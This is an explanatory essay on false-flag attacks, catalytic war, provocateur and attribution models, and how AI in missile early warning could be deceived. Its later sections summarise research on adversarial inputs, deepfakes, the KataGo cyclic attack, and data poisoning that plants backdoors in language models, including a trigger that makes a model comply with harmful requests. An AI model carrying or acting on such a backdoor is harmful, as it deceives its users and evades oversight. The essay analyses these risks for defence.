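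Some actors may not fear retaliation. A terrorist group has no cities to lose, and a leader facing certain defeat may feel there is little left to protect. This removes the main risk of faking an attack, but they would still need a motive. A group that wanted a catastrophe would need the victim to strike, but one that wanted a ransom would not. Officials acting without their government's approval might also fake an attack, since they may welcome a war that the government would dread.

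A leader may want to appear to be under attack. In January 1965 American officials ordered naval patrols back into the Gulf of Tonkin "with the mission of provoking an attack", according to Daniel Ellsberg, a former defence official. Malis (2025) models provocations that benefit both leaders, because one gains security by moving first and the other gains an advantage over opponents at home. A leader looking for a pretext only needs the public to believe that the rival has struck. Such a leader would also have little reason to check a convenient false alarm.

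### Catalytic war

A third party that wants two other states to fight needs the deceived state to strike the wrong country. It might hope to weaken both states or to keep one of them out of another war. Germany had a similar aim in 1917, though it faked nothing. It proposed that Mexico reconquer Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, hoping that a war with Mexico would delay American entry into the war in Europe. Mexico did not take up the offer.

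The term catalytic war comes from chemistry, where a catalyst promotes a reaction without being used up. According to a Modern War Institute article, the main fear during the Cold War was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* retells a fictional version in which Cairo bombs Washington and the Americans retaliate against Russia. The idea had reached academic journals by 1962, when *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) treated it as a subject in its own right.

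Many people nevertheless considered a catalytic nuclear war unworkable. The obvious obstacle for a terrorist group was getting a nuclear weapon. A small nuclear power would already have had one, but it would have needed to hide where the weapon came from, convince one superpower that the other was responsible, and provoke a large response before anyone discovered the truth. If the plotter had an even chance of succeeding at each of these three steps, the plan would have worked one time in eight.

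The superpowers were also poor targets for such a deception. A single explosion would not have looked much like the start of a Soviet attack, which planners expected to involve far more weapons. Because the United States had a second-strike force, its leaders could have investigated before responding. Moscow would have had strong reasons to help them find the real culprit, which might then have faced retaliation from both sides. Even if the plot had succeeded, fallout and economic collapse from the war could have harmed the plotter.

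Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that the idea deserves another look because a third party may no longer need a nuclear weapon. It could manipulate information instead, which Johnson considers increasingly accessible. Leaders overloaded with data tend to rely on quick, intuitive judgements, and in a crisis they tend to expect the worst of a rival.

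In one of Johnson's scenarios, a third party floods social media and public mapping platforms with false satellite images of a state's mobile missile launchers on the move. The state's rival cannot tell whether the images are real and attacks first. In another, hackers fake a video of enemy commanders planning a strike and plant it where the target's intelligence software will collect it. Johnson also describes a "double-sided" attack, in which a third party deceives both states and each blames the other.

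These methods remove the need for a bomb and make it easier to hide the culprit, but they do less to solve the plotter's other problems. A fake video produces no missile plumes, so a government responding to it would have to launch without any sign of an attack from its own sensors. Johnson accepts that less sophisticated groups probably could not attack early-warning satellites and radars, though AI may make such attacks easier. Private diplomatic contacts could also expose the fake before either side acted. The 2008 hoax call to Pakistan's president is a more realistic guide to what a third party can achieve with few resources. It put the air force on alert but did not start a war.

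The double-sided attack deserves more attention because it could produce real evidence. If a false report led one state to disperse its launchers, the other state's satellites would detect a real dispersal. If that state then checked its sensors, the readings would seem to confirm that its rival was preparing for war. The original report could be unconvincing, as long as each side's precautions alarmed the other.

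### How a known provocateur can start a conflict

In these scenarios the third party hides, but *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, a 2012 paper by the economists Baliga and Sjöström, showed that it may not have to. One of their examples is the attack on India's parliament in December 2001, which they attribute to militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. After the Mumbai attacks of 2008, Indian officials clearly distinguished Pakistan's civilian government from the ISI, yet tensions still rose.

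In the model, the leaders of countries A and B each choose a hawkish action, such as mobilising, or a dovish one. The table shows the payoff to either leader.

| | The other leader is hawkish | The other leader is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | −c | μ − c |
| Dovish | −d | 0 |

Here c is the leader's own cost of being hawkish, which the other leader does not know. The gain from being hawkish when the other side is dovish is μ, before subtracting that cost, and d is the loss from being dovish when the other side is hawkish. If the other leader is hawkish with probability p, then choosing the hawkish action instead of the dovish one changes a leader's expected payoff by

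μ − c + (d − μ)p.

When d is larger than μ, this expression rises with p, so each leader is more willing to be hawkish when the other is more likely to be. Economists call such actions strategic complements. A leader with a cost below μ is always hawkish, and one with a cost above d is always dovish. Leaders with costs in between want to match the other side.

Baliga and Sjöström then add a provocateur, who wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish. The provocateur knows A's cost and can send a public message, but cannot affect the payoffs. Since everyone knows what the provocateur wants, nobody would seem to have a reason to listen.

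The message works because the provocateur has a reason not to send it every time. If A is certain to be hawkish or certain to be dovish, a provocation will only make B more hostile, which the provocateur does not want. The provocateur acts only when A is wavering and the provocation will tip A towards the hawkish action. B understands this, expects A to be hawkish, and becomes hawkish too unless its cost is above d. A expects this, which gives A a reason to be hawkish.

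Each leader correctly expects the other to become more hostile, and both know who caused it. Neither has a false belief, so this is not engineered misperception, and tracing a provocation to its source would not be enough to stop the conflict.

### A worked case

Suppose each leader's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, with μ = 2 and d = 6. Without a provocateur, each leader is hawkish if their cost is below a cutoff x. A leader at the cutoff is indifferent, so x = 2 + 4(x/10), which gives x = 3.33. Each leader is therefore hawkish 33 percent of the time, and both are dovish 44 percent of the time.

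A leader of A with a cost of 4 would normally be dovish. B is hawkish a third of the time, so the dovish action has an expected payoff of −2, compared with −2.67 for the hawkish one. After a provocation, B is hawkish unless its cost is above 6, so the chance that B is hawkish rises to 60 percent. The expected payoff is then −3.6 for the dovish action and −3.2 for the hawkish one, so the same leader becomes hawkish.

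A provocation can tip A if A's cost is no higher than 2 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.4. Below some lower cutoff, y, A would have been hawkish anyway. If the provocateur stays silent, B can infer that A's cost is either below y or above 4.4, and that A is therefore hawkish with probability y/(5.6 + y). If x now stands for B's cutoff after silence, the two cutoffs must satisfy

y = 2 + 0.4x and x = 2 + 4y/(5.6 + y).

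The solution is y ≈ 3.41 and x ≈ 3.51. The provocateur acts when A's cost lies between 3.41 and 4.4, or about 10 percent of the time.

| | No provocateur | With a provocateur |
|---|---|---|
| A is hawkish | 33.3% | 44.0% |
| B is hawkish | 33.3% | 37.6% |
| Both are dovish | 44.4% | 36.3% |
| Both are hawkish | 11.1% | 17.9% |

Silence from the provocateur also makes matters slightly worse. B is hawkish 35.1 percent of the time after silence, compared with 33.3 percent when there is no provocateur. After silence, B can rule out the wavering leaders of A, all of whom would have been dovish without a provocateur, which leaves a more hostile group. Baliga and Sjöström compare this inference to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is a clue.

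Both leaders would be better off without the provocateur, whatever their costs. The provocateur gains only when A's cost is between 3.33 and 4.4, which happens about 11 percent of the time. In all other cases, A does what it would have done anyway, but B is more likely to be hawkish.

The two leaders could also ignore the provocateur. If each expected the other to do so, both would return to the behaviour in the first column of the table. The model does not determine which outcome will occur. Baliga and Sjöström point out that an appeal for calm may not help, because a leader who intended to be hawkish would also want the other side to stand down. Restraint can also hurt a leader politically. Their example is Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because he had failed to deal effectively with the Iranian hostage crisis. If leaders gain enough popularity by hitting back, and some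 technical conditions hold, ignoring the provocation is no longer a stable outcome.

The provocateur's influence also depends on how much each side would lose if caught unprepared (d). If d falls from 6 to 3 in the worked case, the provocateur lowers the chance that both sides stay dovish only from 60.5 to 59.9 percent. A second-strike force should have a similar effect, since a state that can absorb an attack and retaliate loses less by waiting. If d falls below μ, each side prefers to back down when it expects the other to be hawkish, and the provocateur has no influence.

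Baliga and Sjöström also consider a provocateur who does not know A's cost. Such a provocateur may make B hawkish while A stays dovish, which is the provocateur's worst outcome. Provocation is more attractive when tensions are high and both sides are already likely to be hawkish. Adding a second provocateur, in B, does not necessarily increase the danger, because A can learn something about B from what B's provocateur does.

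### Testing the provocateur in a laboratory

In *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017) tested this theory with 200 participants at a university in Mexico City. Two dovish players earned 95 points each. A dovish player who faced a hawkish one earned 10. A hawkish player earned 95 points minus a private cost, plus 10 more if the other player was dovish. Each player's cost was a random number from 0 to 95.

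Some groups had only these two players. Others had a third player who saw the first player's cost and then publicly sent either a hawkish or a dovish message. The third player was either a provocateur, who earned more when the first player was hawkish and the second dovish, or a peacemaker, who earned more when both were dovish. Everyone knew the third player's incentives. Participants played twelve paid rounds of one version, with new partners and roles assigned at random each round, and then twelve of another.

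The theory predicted that provocateurs would send hawkish messages about 11 percent of the time, and only when the first player's cost was in the middle of the range. In fact, 49.5 percent of their messages were hawkish, with no significant relationship to the cost. The messages therefore revealed nothing about the first player, and players following the theory would have ignored them.

The players responded to them anyway. The table shows how often they chose the hawkish action in the first half of the experiment, after adjusting for their costs.

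| Message | Hawkish choices |
|---|---|
| No third player | 36% |
| Hawkish, from a provocateur | 46% |
| Dovish, from a provocateur | 23% |
| Hawkish, from a peacemaker | 57% |
| Dovish, from a peacemaker | 15% |

The 57 percent figure is based on few cases, because peacemakers sent only 15 hawkish messages out of 168. The difference between the two dovish messages was not statistically significant, so players seem to have cared more about the message than about who sent it.

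Evdokimov and Garfagnini explain this with an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. When people want to match each other's choices, a conspicuous suggestion can become a focal point, an option each person chooses because they expect the others to. A player who wants to match a rival may follow a hawkish message simply because the rival has heard it too.

The theory also fails to predict the overall effects. It predicts that a provocateur makes conflict more likely, but players made hawkish choices 33.8 percent of the time with a provocateur and 36.4 percent of the time without a third player, an insignificant difference. The provocateurs' dovish messages had offset their hawkish ones. The theory also predicts that a peacemaker makes no difference, but hawkish choices fell to 18.5 percent with a peacemaker. This is some evidence that a public call for calm could counter a provocation.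 However, players who had first practised without a third player no longer responded differently to a peacemaker's two messages, though they still did to a provocateur's.

Participants earned about $14 on average, and no country was at risk, so these percentages are not estimates of how leaders would behave. The experiment supports the broad claim that a known provocateur's public message can make both sides more hostile, but not Baliga and Sjöström's explanation, which requires provocateurs to choose carefully when to send messages.

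### Whom a false flag is likely to blame

A deceiver who wants to shift blame must choose someone to frame. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model a defender facing several possible attackers, at most one of which can attack at a time. The defender's evidence may be a false alarm, miss a real attack or point to the wrong attacker. The defender retaliates against a suspect when it is sure enough that the suspect is guilty. Each attacker weighs its gain from attacking against the added risk of retaliation.

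In this model, one attacker's aggression encourages the others. If North Korea attacks more often, the defender becomes more suspicious of North Korea after each attack it detects, and less suspicious of everyone else. Attacking is then less risky for the others, so they attack more often too. Baliga and colleagues therefore criticise the idea of deterring each rival separately. A defender that concentrated on Russia and China would encourage other attackers, and their attacks would make it less suspicious of Russia and China.

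They also extend the model to let one attacker imitate the others. Other things being equal, that attacker is more likely to imitate a state that attacks often, whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, or whose methods are easy to copy. Suppose a state carries out 18 attacks that bear its marks, and an imitator adds two more. When the defender sees those marks, there is a 10 percent chance that the imitator is responsible. If the state had carried out three attacks instead, the chance would be 40 percent, and the defender would be much more likely to suspect a false flag.

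Several cyberattacks fit this pattern. American officials concluded that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, attacked computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, using North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a likely suspect because of earlier attacks, including one on Sony Pictures. Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East, according to the US National Security Agency.

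A bad reputation can also protect a guilty state. Because other attackers have a reason to operate through Chinese computers, Chinese hackers can plausibly say someone has framed them. In 2009, investigators traced a worldwide espionage network to China. They thought the Chinese government might be responsible, but that another state might instead have run the operation from there to mislead them.

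Investigators can blame a known rival for an attack even if nobody tried to frame that rival. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, the US Defense Department discovered intrusions into its networks that seemed to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and they sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before learning that the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

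False flags are easier to use in cyberattacks than in missile attacks. Baliga and colleagues quote William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defence, who said in 2010 that a missile "comes with a return address". Satellites can see where a missile takes off, so a state that fired one from its own territory would struggle to blame anyone else. A missile launched from a submarine would be harder to trace to its owner, and someone who tampered with a warning system's computers might leave no clear trace.

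### How better detection can weaken deterrence

Baliga and colleagues found that some improvements in a defender's evidence help it deter attacks, but others do not. In one of their examples, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who is responsible.

Suppose that Israel and Saudi Arabia each have 30 opportunities to attack Iran. At first Israel attacks 24 times. Iran misses eight of these attacks, and the other 16 produce evidence pointing to Israel. Saudi Arabia attacks 15 times. Iran misses five of these attacks, five produce evidence pointing to Israel, and five produce evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia. The evidence therefore points to Israel 21 times, and Israel is responsible for 16 of those attacks, or 76 percent, so Iran retaliates. Iran also retaliates when the evidence points to Saudi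 Arabia, because that evidence is always correct.

Iran now improves its sensors and detects the eight Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but these look like Saudi attacks. Of the 13 attacks that seem Saudi, eight are Israeli and five are Saudi, so Iran can no longer be sure enough of who attacked to retaliate against either country. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation and attacks at all 30 opportunities. Ten of those attacks seem Israeli, which lowers Israel's share of the attacks that seem Israeli to 16 out of 26, or 62 percent. Iran therefore stops retaliating after those as well, and Israel also begins to attack at every opportunity, so improving its sensors has left Iran unable to deter either country.

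More precise evidence can also weaken deterrence when there is only one possible attacker. In another example, the United States detects three quarters of North Korean attacks but also has a false alarm in a quarter of quiet periods. It is willing to retaliate if an alarm is at least 50 percent likely to be real. North Korea attacks in a quarter of periods, so 400 periods would produce 75 real alarms and 75 false ones.

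American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and find it in a third of the attacks they detect. They can be certain that North Korea was responsible for those 25 attacks. The remaining alarms now come from 50 real attacks and 75 quiet periods, so an alarm without the code is only 40 percent likely to be real and no longer justifies retaliation. The code does not turn up often enough for retaliation in those cases alone to deter North Korea, so it attacks more. The discovery therefore raises the rate of attack from 25 to 33 percent of periods, at which point an alarm without the code is again 50 percent likely to be real and the United States is again willing to retaliate after some of these alarms.

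Both examples assume that attackers know roughly what the defender can detect. If the United States could keep its discovery secret, North Korea would not change its behaviour, and the more precise evidence could only help.

In this model, a defender always strengthens deterrence by reducing false alarms, or by detecting more attacks if it can identify the attackers correctly. It may be better off missing an attack that is likely to make it suspect the wrong state. Reducing false alarms sometimes requires only better coordination. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but it turned out to be a test by hackers the party's Michigan branch had hired.

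Announcing a policy in advance can help if attackers believe the defender will follow it. The best policy in the model increases retaliation only after some alarms. In an example with weak and strong evidence of an attack, a defender that decides case by case retaliates half the time after either kind. A defender that can commit in advance does better by retaliating three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence. Deterrence makes real attacks rarer, so a larger share of the alarms based on weak evidence are false.

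Baliga and colleagues consider a proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack that comes from their territory. The location of a computer is weak evidence of who is using it, so the policy could lead to retaliation against innocent states. It would also help anyone trying to start a catalytic war, who would only have to route an attack through the country they wanted the victim to hit.

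## How machine-learning systems in the warning chain can be misled

Armed forces increasingly use learned models to interpret their data, although none of the recorded deceptions worked by corrupting one. A learned model is software that works out from examples how to label or describe its input, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. For instance, a model trained on many radar tracks of known origin might sort new tracks into missiles and harmless objects. Its builders can measure how often it is right on similar examples, but they may not know which unusual inputs will make it fail.

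A rival could search for inputs that the model misclassifies and present them to it, or corrupt the training examples so that the model learns a flaw. It could also forge an image, a voice or a report, and rely on the model or a human analyst to treat the forgery as evidence.

### Where the United States uses AI in warning

According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), American early-warning systems already use semi-automated software to detect and track possible missile launches, while human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks by classifying objects according to their speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data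 and find connections that analysts might miss.

The Space Force also wants to shoot down missiles from orbit. Space Systems Command, which buys its equipment, says that AI must link the tracking satellites and interceptors, and plans a demonstration by 2028. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) presents AI as a decision-support tool for operators with more information than they can absorb. Lockheed Martin sells such systems, so this is evidence of what the industry offers, but not of how well it works.

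AI is better established in intelligence analysis. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses it to interpret drone and satellite footage. Military leaders say Maven has greatly shortened the time needed to find and strike targets, but the Brennan Center, a policy institute, warns that many claims about military AI remain untested. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which gives its employees general AI tools, according to Dumbacher's Foreign Affairs article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025). The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 showed how an error from such a tool can reach military commanders.

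| Use of AI | Status |
|---|---|
| Interpreting drone and satellite footage | In use |
| General AI tools for Pentagon staff | In use since December 2025 |
| Filtering out false missile tracks | In development in 2024 |
| Combining satellite, radar and intelligence data | Planned |
| Linking missile tracking to interceptors in orbit | Planned, with a demonstration by 2028 |
| Matching a launch's heat signature to past launches | Proposed |
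| Recognising faulty warning sensors | Proposed |

Nothing in these accounts suggests that a machine-learning model decides whether the United States is under attack. A model could still influence that decision by removing a track from an operator's screen or by writing the summary that a commander reads.

### Inputs altered to cause an error

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a model give the wrong answer. Slight changes can be enough because their effects can add up. Suppose a program multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixel values by either 1 or −1, adds up the results, and reports a missile if the total is above zero. Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by 0.01 will typically shift the total by about 1, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the program can choose the direction of each 0.01 change so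 that none cancel out, which shifts the total by 100. A program that copes well with noise may therefore still be easy to mislead with changes of the same size.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) suggests that machine-learning models are vulnerable to attack partly because they store more concepts than they have dimensions. These concepts overlap, so an attacker can disturb one by changing another. A larger model has more dimensions but also learns more concepts, so the overlap may persist. Whether this explains attacks on the most capable models is still an open question.

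Models differ greatly in how easily they can be fooled. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested more than 30 image models against several classes of attack. The attacks' average success rate ranged from under 10 percent against the most robust models to about 64 percent against the least robust. A buyer could therefore reduce the danger considerably by choosing a robust model, although the attacks sometimes fooled even the best ones.

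Making a model larger seems to protect it only a little against attacks. Adversarial training, in which developers add attacks to the training examples, has a clearer effect, but mostly against the type of attack they added. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of AI models, describes the resulting cycle of attacks and defences. Adversarial training stopped early attacks that altered an image in one step, so researchers developed attacks that worked in several steps. Other researchers found a defence against those, but later attacks defeated it too.

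*Bigger Is Safer* (2026), by contrast, found that in a simple mathematical setting, increasing a model's capacity reduced the risk from attacks more than three traditional kinds of defence did, though the larger model cost more to run. It also found that the number of extra examples a model needs to withstand an attack grows roughly with the square of the attack's strength, so an attack twice as strong requires about four times as many. A test on language data showed the same trend, but the paper describes that test as a check for contradictions, not a validation of the theory.

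In a more recent experiment, reported in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI agents wrote attacks on a humanoid robot's sensor readings and motor commands, while other agents wrote defences. Without an attack, the robot reached its goal in all 16 runs. Attacks stopped the undefended robot in 30 of 40 runs. With the defences in place, the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 further runs against those attacks.

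In another 30 runs, the defended robot faced attacks that had failed to stop the undefended one. It reached its goal in only 14 of them, which suggests that some defences made matters worse once an attack was under way. After the defenders limited how fast the robot's reported progress could rise, a later attack adapted by falsifying it more slowly.

None of these experiments attacked a missile-warning sensor, which would be harder in at least one respect. Someone who has a digital image can change any pixel, but a rival that has not broken into a satellite's system can influence its detector only through the light that reaches it. The rival would also have to guess how the classifier would respond. If the deception worked, however, software designed to discard false missile tracks could discard a real one, and the warning system could miss an attack.

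### Poisoned training data

Attackers often use data poisoning to create a backdoor, a flaw that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are likely to miss it, because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share, such as 0.1 percent, which would make large models difficult to poison because developers train them on far more text. Souly and Rando's team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

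Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which linked a trigger phrase to random text. The attack succeeded if a model wrote normally until it saw the trigger and then produced gibberish. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

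The table shows a large difference from the old assumption. It compares the number of documents an attacker would need to control 0.1 percent of the data with the number that was enough in the experiment. Each poisoned document contained about 1,680 tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Model size | Training data | Documents needed for 0.1% | Documents that were enough | Their share of the data |
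|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | About 7,100 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | About 155,000 | 250 | 0.00016% |

This may be because larger models learn more from each example, including the poisoned ones. The number of poisoned documents also mattered most in two other experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that it complied when the trigger appeared. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data.

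A burst of gibberish would alert the user that something was wrong, whereas someone attacking a warning system would want a believable false report or all-clear. Souly and colleagues did not test whether so few documents could produce either. Their largest model was also far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and the trend might not continue at that size. An attacker who planted a backdoor would still have to get the trigger into the model's input at the right moment. That could be simple if the model reads news and public posts, but much harder if it reads only radar data.

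A rival may also be able to influence the data used to train a model. A model that classifies missile tracks would be trained mainly on military records, which are harder for an outsider to alter than the public web, where developers get much of the training data for language models. But Dumbacher points out that no recordings of a nuclear missile attack exist, so developers would have to combine data from missile tests and space tracking with synthetic (computer-generated) examples. An attacker could try to infiltrate whoever produces the synthetic examples. A rival also has limited influence over the real examples, because it conducts some of the missile tests itself.

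### Forged images, voices and reports

A deepfake is a convincing image, video or recording made or altered with AI. Dumbacher gives two wartime examples. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a widely shared video falsely showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. In 2023 another deepfake led people to believe that President Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to announce a full mobilisation.

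Neither deepfake is known to have set off a military alert, but Dumbacher describes how a deepfake could influence the response to an alarm. When American sensors report a threat, officials look for confirmation in classified and public sources, which may include foreign leaders' recent statements and local accounts on social media and in foreign news. A forger with no access to any military system could therefore fake an announcement by an enemy leader that might seem to confirm a false alarm, or make a routine missile test look like the start of an attack.

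A leader might also see the forgery before any analyst does. Dumbacher observes that President Trump and many of his advisers sometimes repost deepfakes on social media, and that a US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without consulting anyone. Satellites and radars would show no attack, so a president who shares a fake video wouldn't necessarily launch missiles because of one. The danger is greater when sensor readings are already ambiguous.

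AI also makes it easier to send a different forgery to each person. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear risks. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, they warn that an adversary could use commercial data to identify people with nuclear duties and then deceive them through personal email, texts, calls or social media. Often only the recipients would know about these messages, so no one else could challenge them. If different false messages led several officers to the same conclusion, their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

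Forgery-detection software can help, but the reliability of its results depends on how common forgeries are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine videos. In a quiet week when one video in 1,000 is fake, a video that passes has only about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being fake. In a crisis when half the videos are fake, the chance is almost 1 in 10.

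The detector's warnings are also least useful in quiet times. In the quiet week, about 98 percent of the videos it flags are genuine, so its users may learn to ignore it before a crisis begins. A careful forger would test each fake on publicly available detectors and send only those that pass, so the 90 percent catch rate, measured on ordinary fakes, would be too optimistic.

### How Go programs lost to weak opponents

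The board game Go provides some of the clearest evidence that a very capable program can have a simple weakness. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and capture a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, another Go program. The new program won more than 97 percent of its games against a version of KataGo with enough thinking time to play at a superhuman level, though amateurs could beat the new program. Training it took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

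An adversarial program's main method against the Go program KataGo was the cyclic attack. It led KataGo to form a loop of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the loop. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save its stones. Human experts learned to use the attack, which also worked against several other superhuman Go programs.

KataGo's developer explains in the comments on *Beyond the Board* that such loops rarely form when the program plays itself, so it has too few examples to learn how to handle them. They also come in an enormous number of variations, and what the program learns from ordinary fights doesn't seem to carry over.

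In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already put the first in place by adding hand-picked examples of the attack to the program's training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which one program learned to attack and the other learned to defend. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's design caused the vulnerability.

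The first two defences worked well against attacks that the defended programs had trained on. After training on the hand-picked positions, for example, KataGo never lost to the original attacker. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table shows how often the new attackers won. The search figures measure how much the defended program explored before each move, and a figure of 64 is enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

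| Defended program | Search per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with hand-picked examples, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with hand-picked examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the loop. People found the variations no harder to defend against, but each one fooled the programs again. The attack that won 91 percent of games instead used a rule against repeating earlier positions. The program had this rule but had not learned to apply it in that situation. According to KataGo's developer, the exact form of the rule makes no difference in more than 99.9 percent of positions, but the attacker had found one where it decided the game.

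The defences did make attacks more difficult. More search also helped against some attacks. The attacker that won 81 percent of games at a search level of 512 won only 4 percent at 4,096. In the nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program secure, if researchers could find those attacks using less computing power.

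In 2026 KataGo's developers released a stronger version based on transformers, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. No published test appears to show whether this version resists the cyclic attack. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because Tseng and colleagues' own transformer program had the same weakness, although it was also weaker at ordinary Go.

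In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, as 권 (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다*. The result is little evidence about the cyclic attack, because Shin started each game with an advantage of two stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin won the second game by simplifying the position early and protecting his starting lead, which is a sound way to play against any stronger opponent.

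### From Go to warning systems and superintelligence

The Go results show that a very skilled system can still be exploitable. KataGo plays well in the positions that usually arise, but its robustness depends on how badly it can play in positions an opponent chooses. Researchers found ways to exploit it even though Go ought to make robustness easier to achieve, since the rules are fixed, each move offers a limited number of choices, and the program trains against an opponent that is trying to win.

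Missile-warning models also lack experience of what they are meant to detect, because there has never been a mass nuclear attack to learn from. A model could therefore perform well for years on test launches and satellites falling out of orbit, but fail during such an attack.

But a state trying to deceive a rival's warning system would lack several advantages the Go attackers had. They could submit any position to the program they were attacking, see how it would respond, and play as many games as they needed. A state would have to practise on an imperfect copy of the warning system, and its attack might not work on the real one. The original cyclic attacker, trained against KataGo, won only 2.5 percent of its games against the vision transformer until the researchers retrained the attacker. Failure would also be more serious for a state. A Go attacker that wins 56 percent of its games can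 simply play again after a loss, but a state that tried to fake or hide a nuclear attack might get only one attempt.

KataGo also chose its moves without any outside check. In a warning system, another sensor or an operator who asks to see the raw data might catch a model's error. An attacker would usually have to combine an attack on the model with some other deception to get past those checks.

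The results are harder to apply to a superintelligence. KataGo can only play Go, and during a game it does not learn from its mistakes or consider why a weak opponent is making odd moves. A superintelligence should be able to do both, and would presumably notice a trap that amateurs can learn to avoid. It might also find and correct its own weaknesses before a rival found them.

However, KataGo's developers had known about the cyclic attack since 2022 and added examples of it to the training, but they still had not removed the weakness by 2024. A superintelligence might have flaws that are just as persistent but too subtle for people to recognise, and a rival superintelligence would be much better at finding them than the researchers who attacked KataGo. The experiments don't show whether the attacker or the defender would win, but they do show that a defender's general ability is not enough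 reason to assume that it would win.

### Whether AI would make warning more reliable

The main argument for using AI is that it can check more evidence in the time available. Agahi suggests that software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, then check whether other sensors and intelligence agree. It could also recognise unusual patterns in a sensor's readings that point to a fault, which would be valuable because technical failures have caused several false alarms. The experts interviewed by Shaw and colleagues also saw greater confidence in warning as one of the main opportunities of new technology.

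The same checks could expose a deception. If a video appeared to show missile launchers leaving their base, software could compare the shadows with the time of day and the roads with recent satellite images, and check whether the footage had appeared before. An analyst could do this too, but perhaps not within ten minutes.

These benefits shrink if the checks share a weakness. The cyclic attack worked against Go programs built by different teams, so using models from two companies would not guarantee independent errors. A simple program that applied the laws of motion to a missile track might be a better second check than another learned model, because it would probably fail for different reasons.

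Dumbacher thinks the risks outweigh the benefits and would keep AI out of nuclear early warning and command. One reason is the lack of data from real attacks. Another is that people often can't tell why a model reached its conclusion, and those with average familiarity with AI tend to accept its output without checking for errors. Dumbacher would limit AI in nuclear command networks to cybersecurity, administration and simple tasks such as making sure backup power comes on. Dumbacher also proposes rules about human control, but Shaw and colleagues warn that these may not be enough if AI has corrupted the information people use to decide.

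Missing data is a bigger problem for some tasks than for others. States have recorded many missile launches, so developers can use real examples to train a model to distinguish a missile from sunlight or a falling satellite, but they have no examples of the start of a nuclear war to train it to recognise one. Agahi similarly distinguishes detecting a launch, which AI may do well, from judging whether it is a threat, which depends on the political and military situation.

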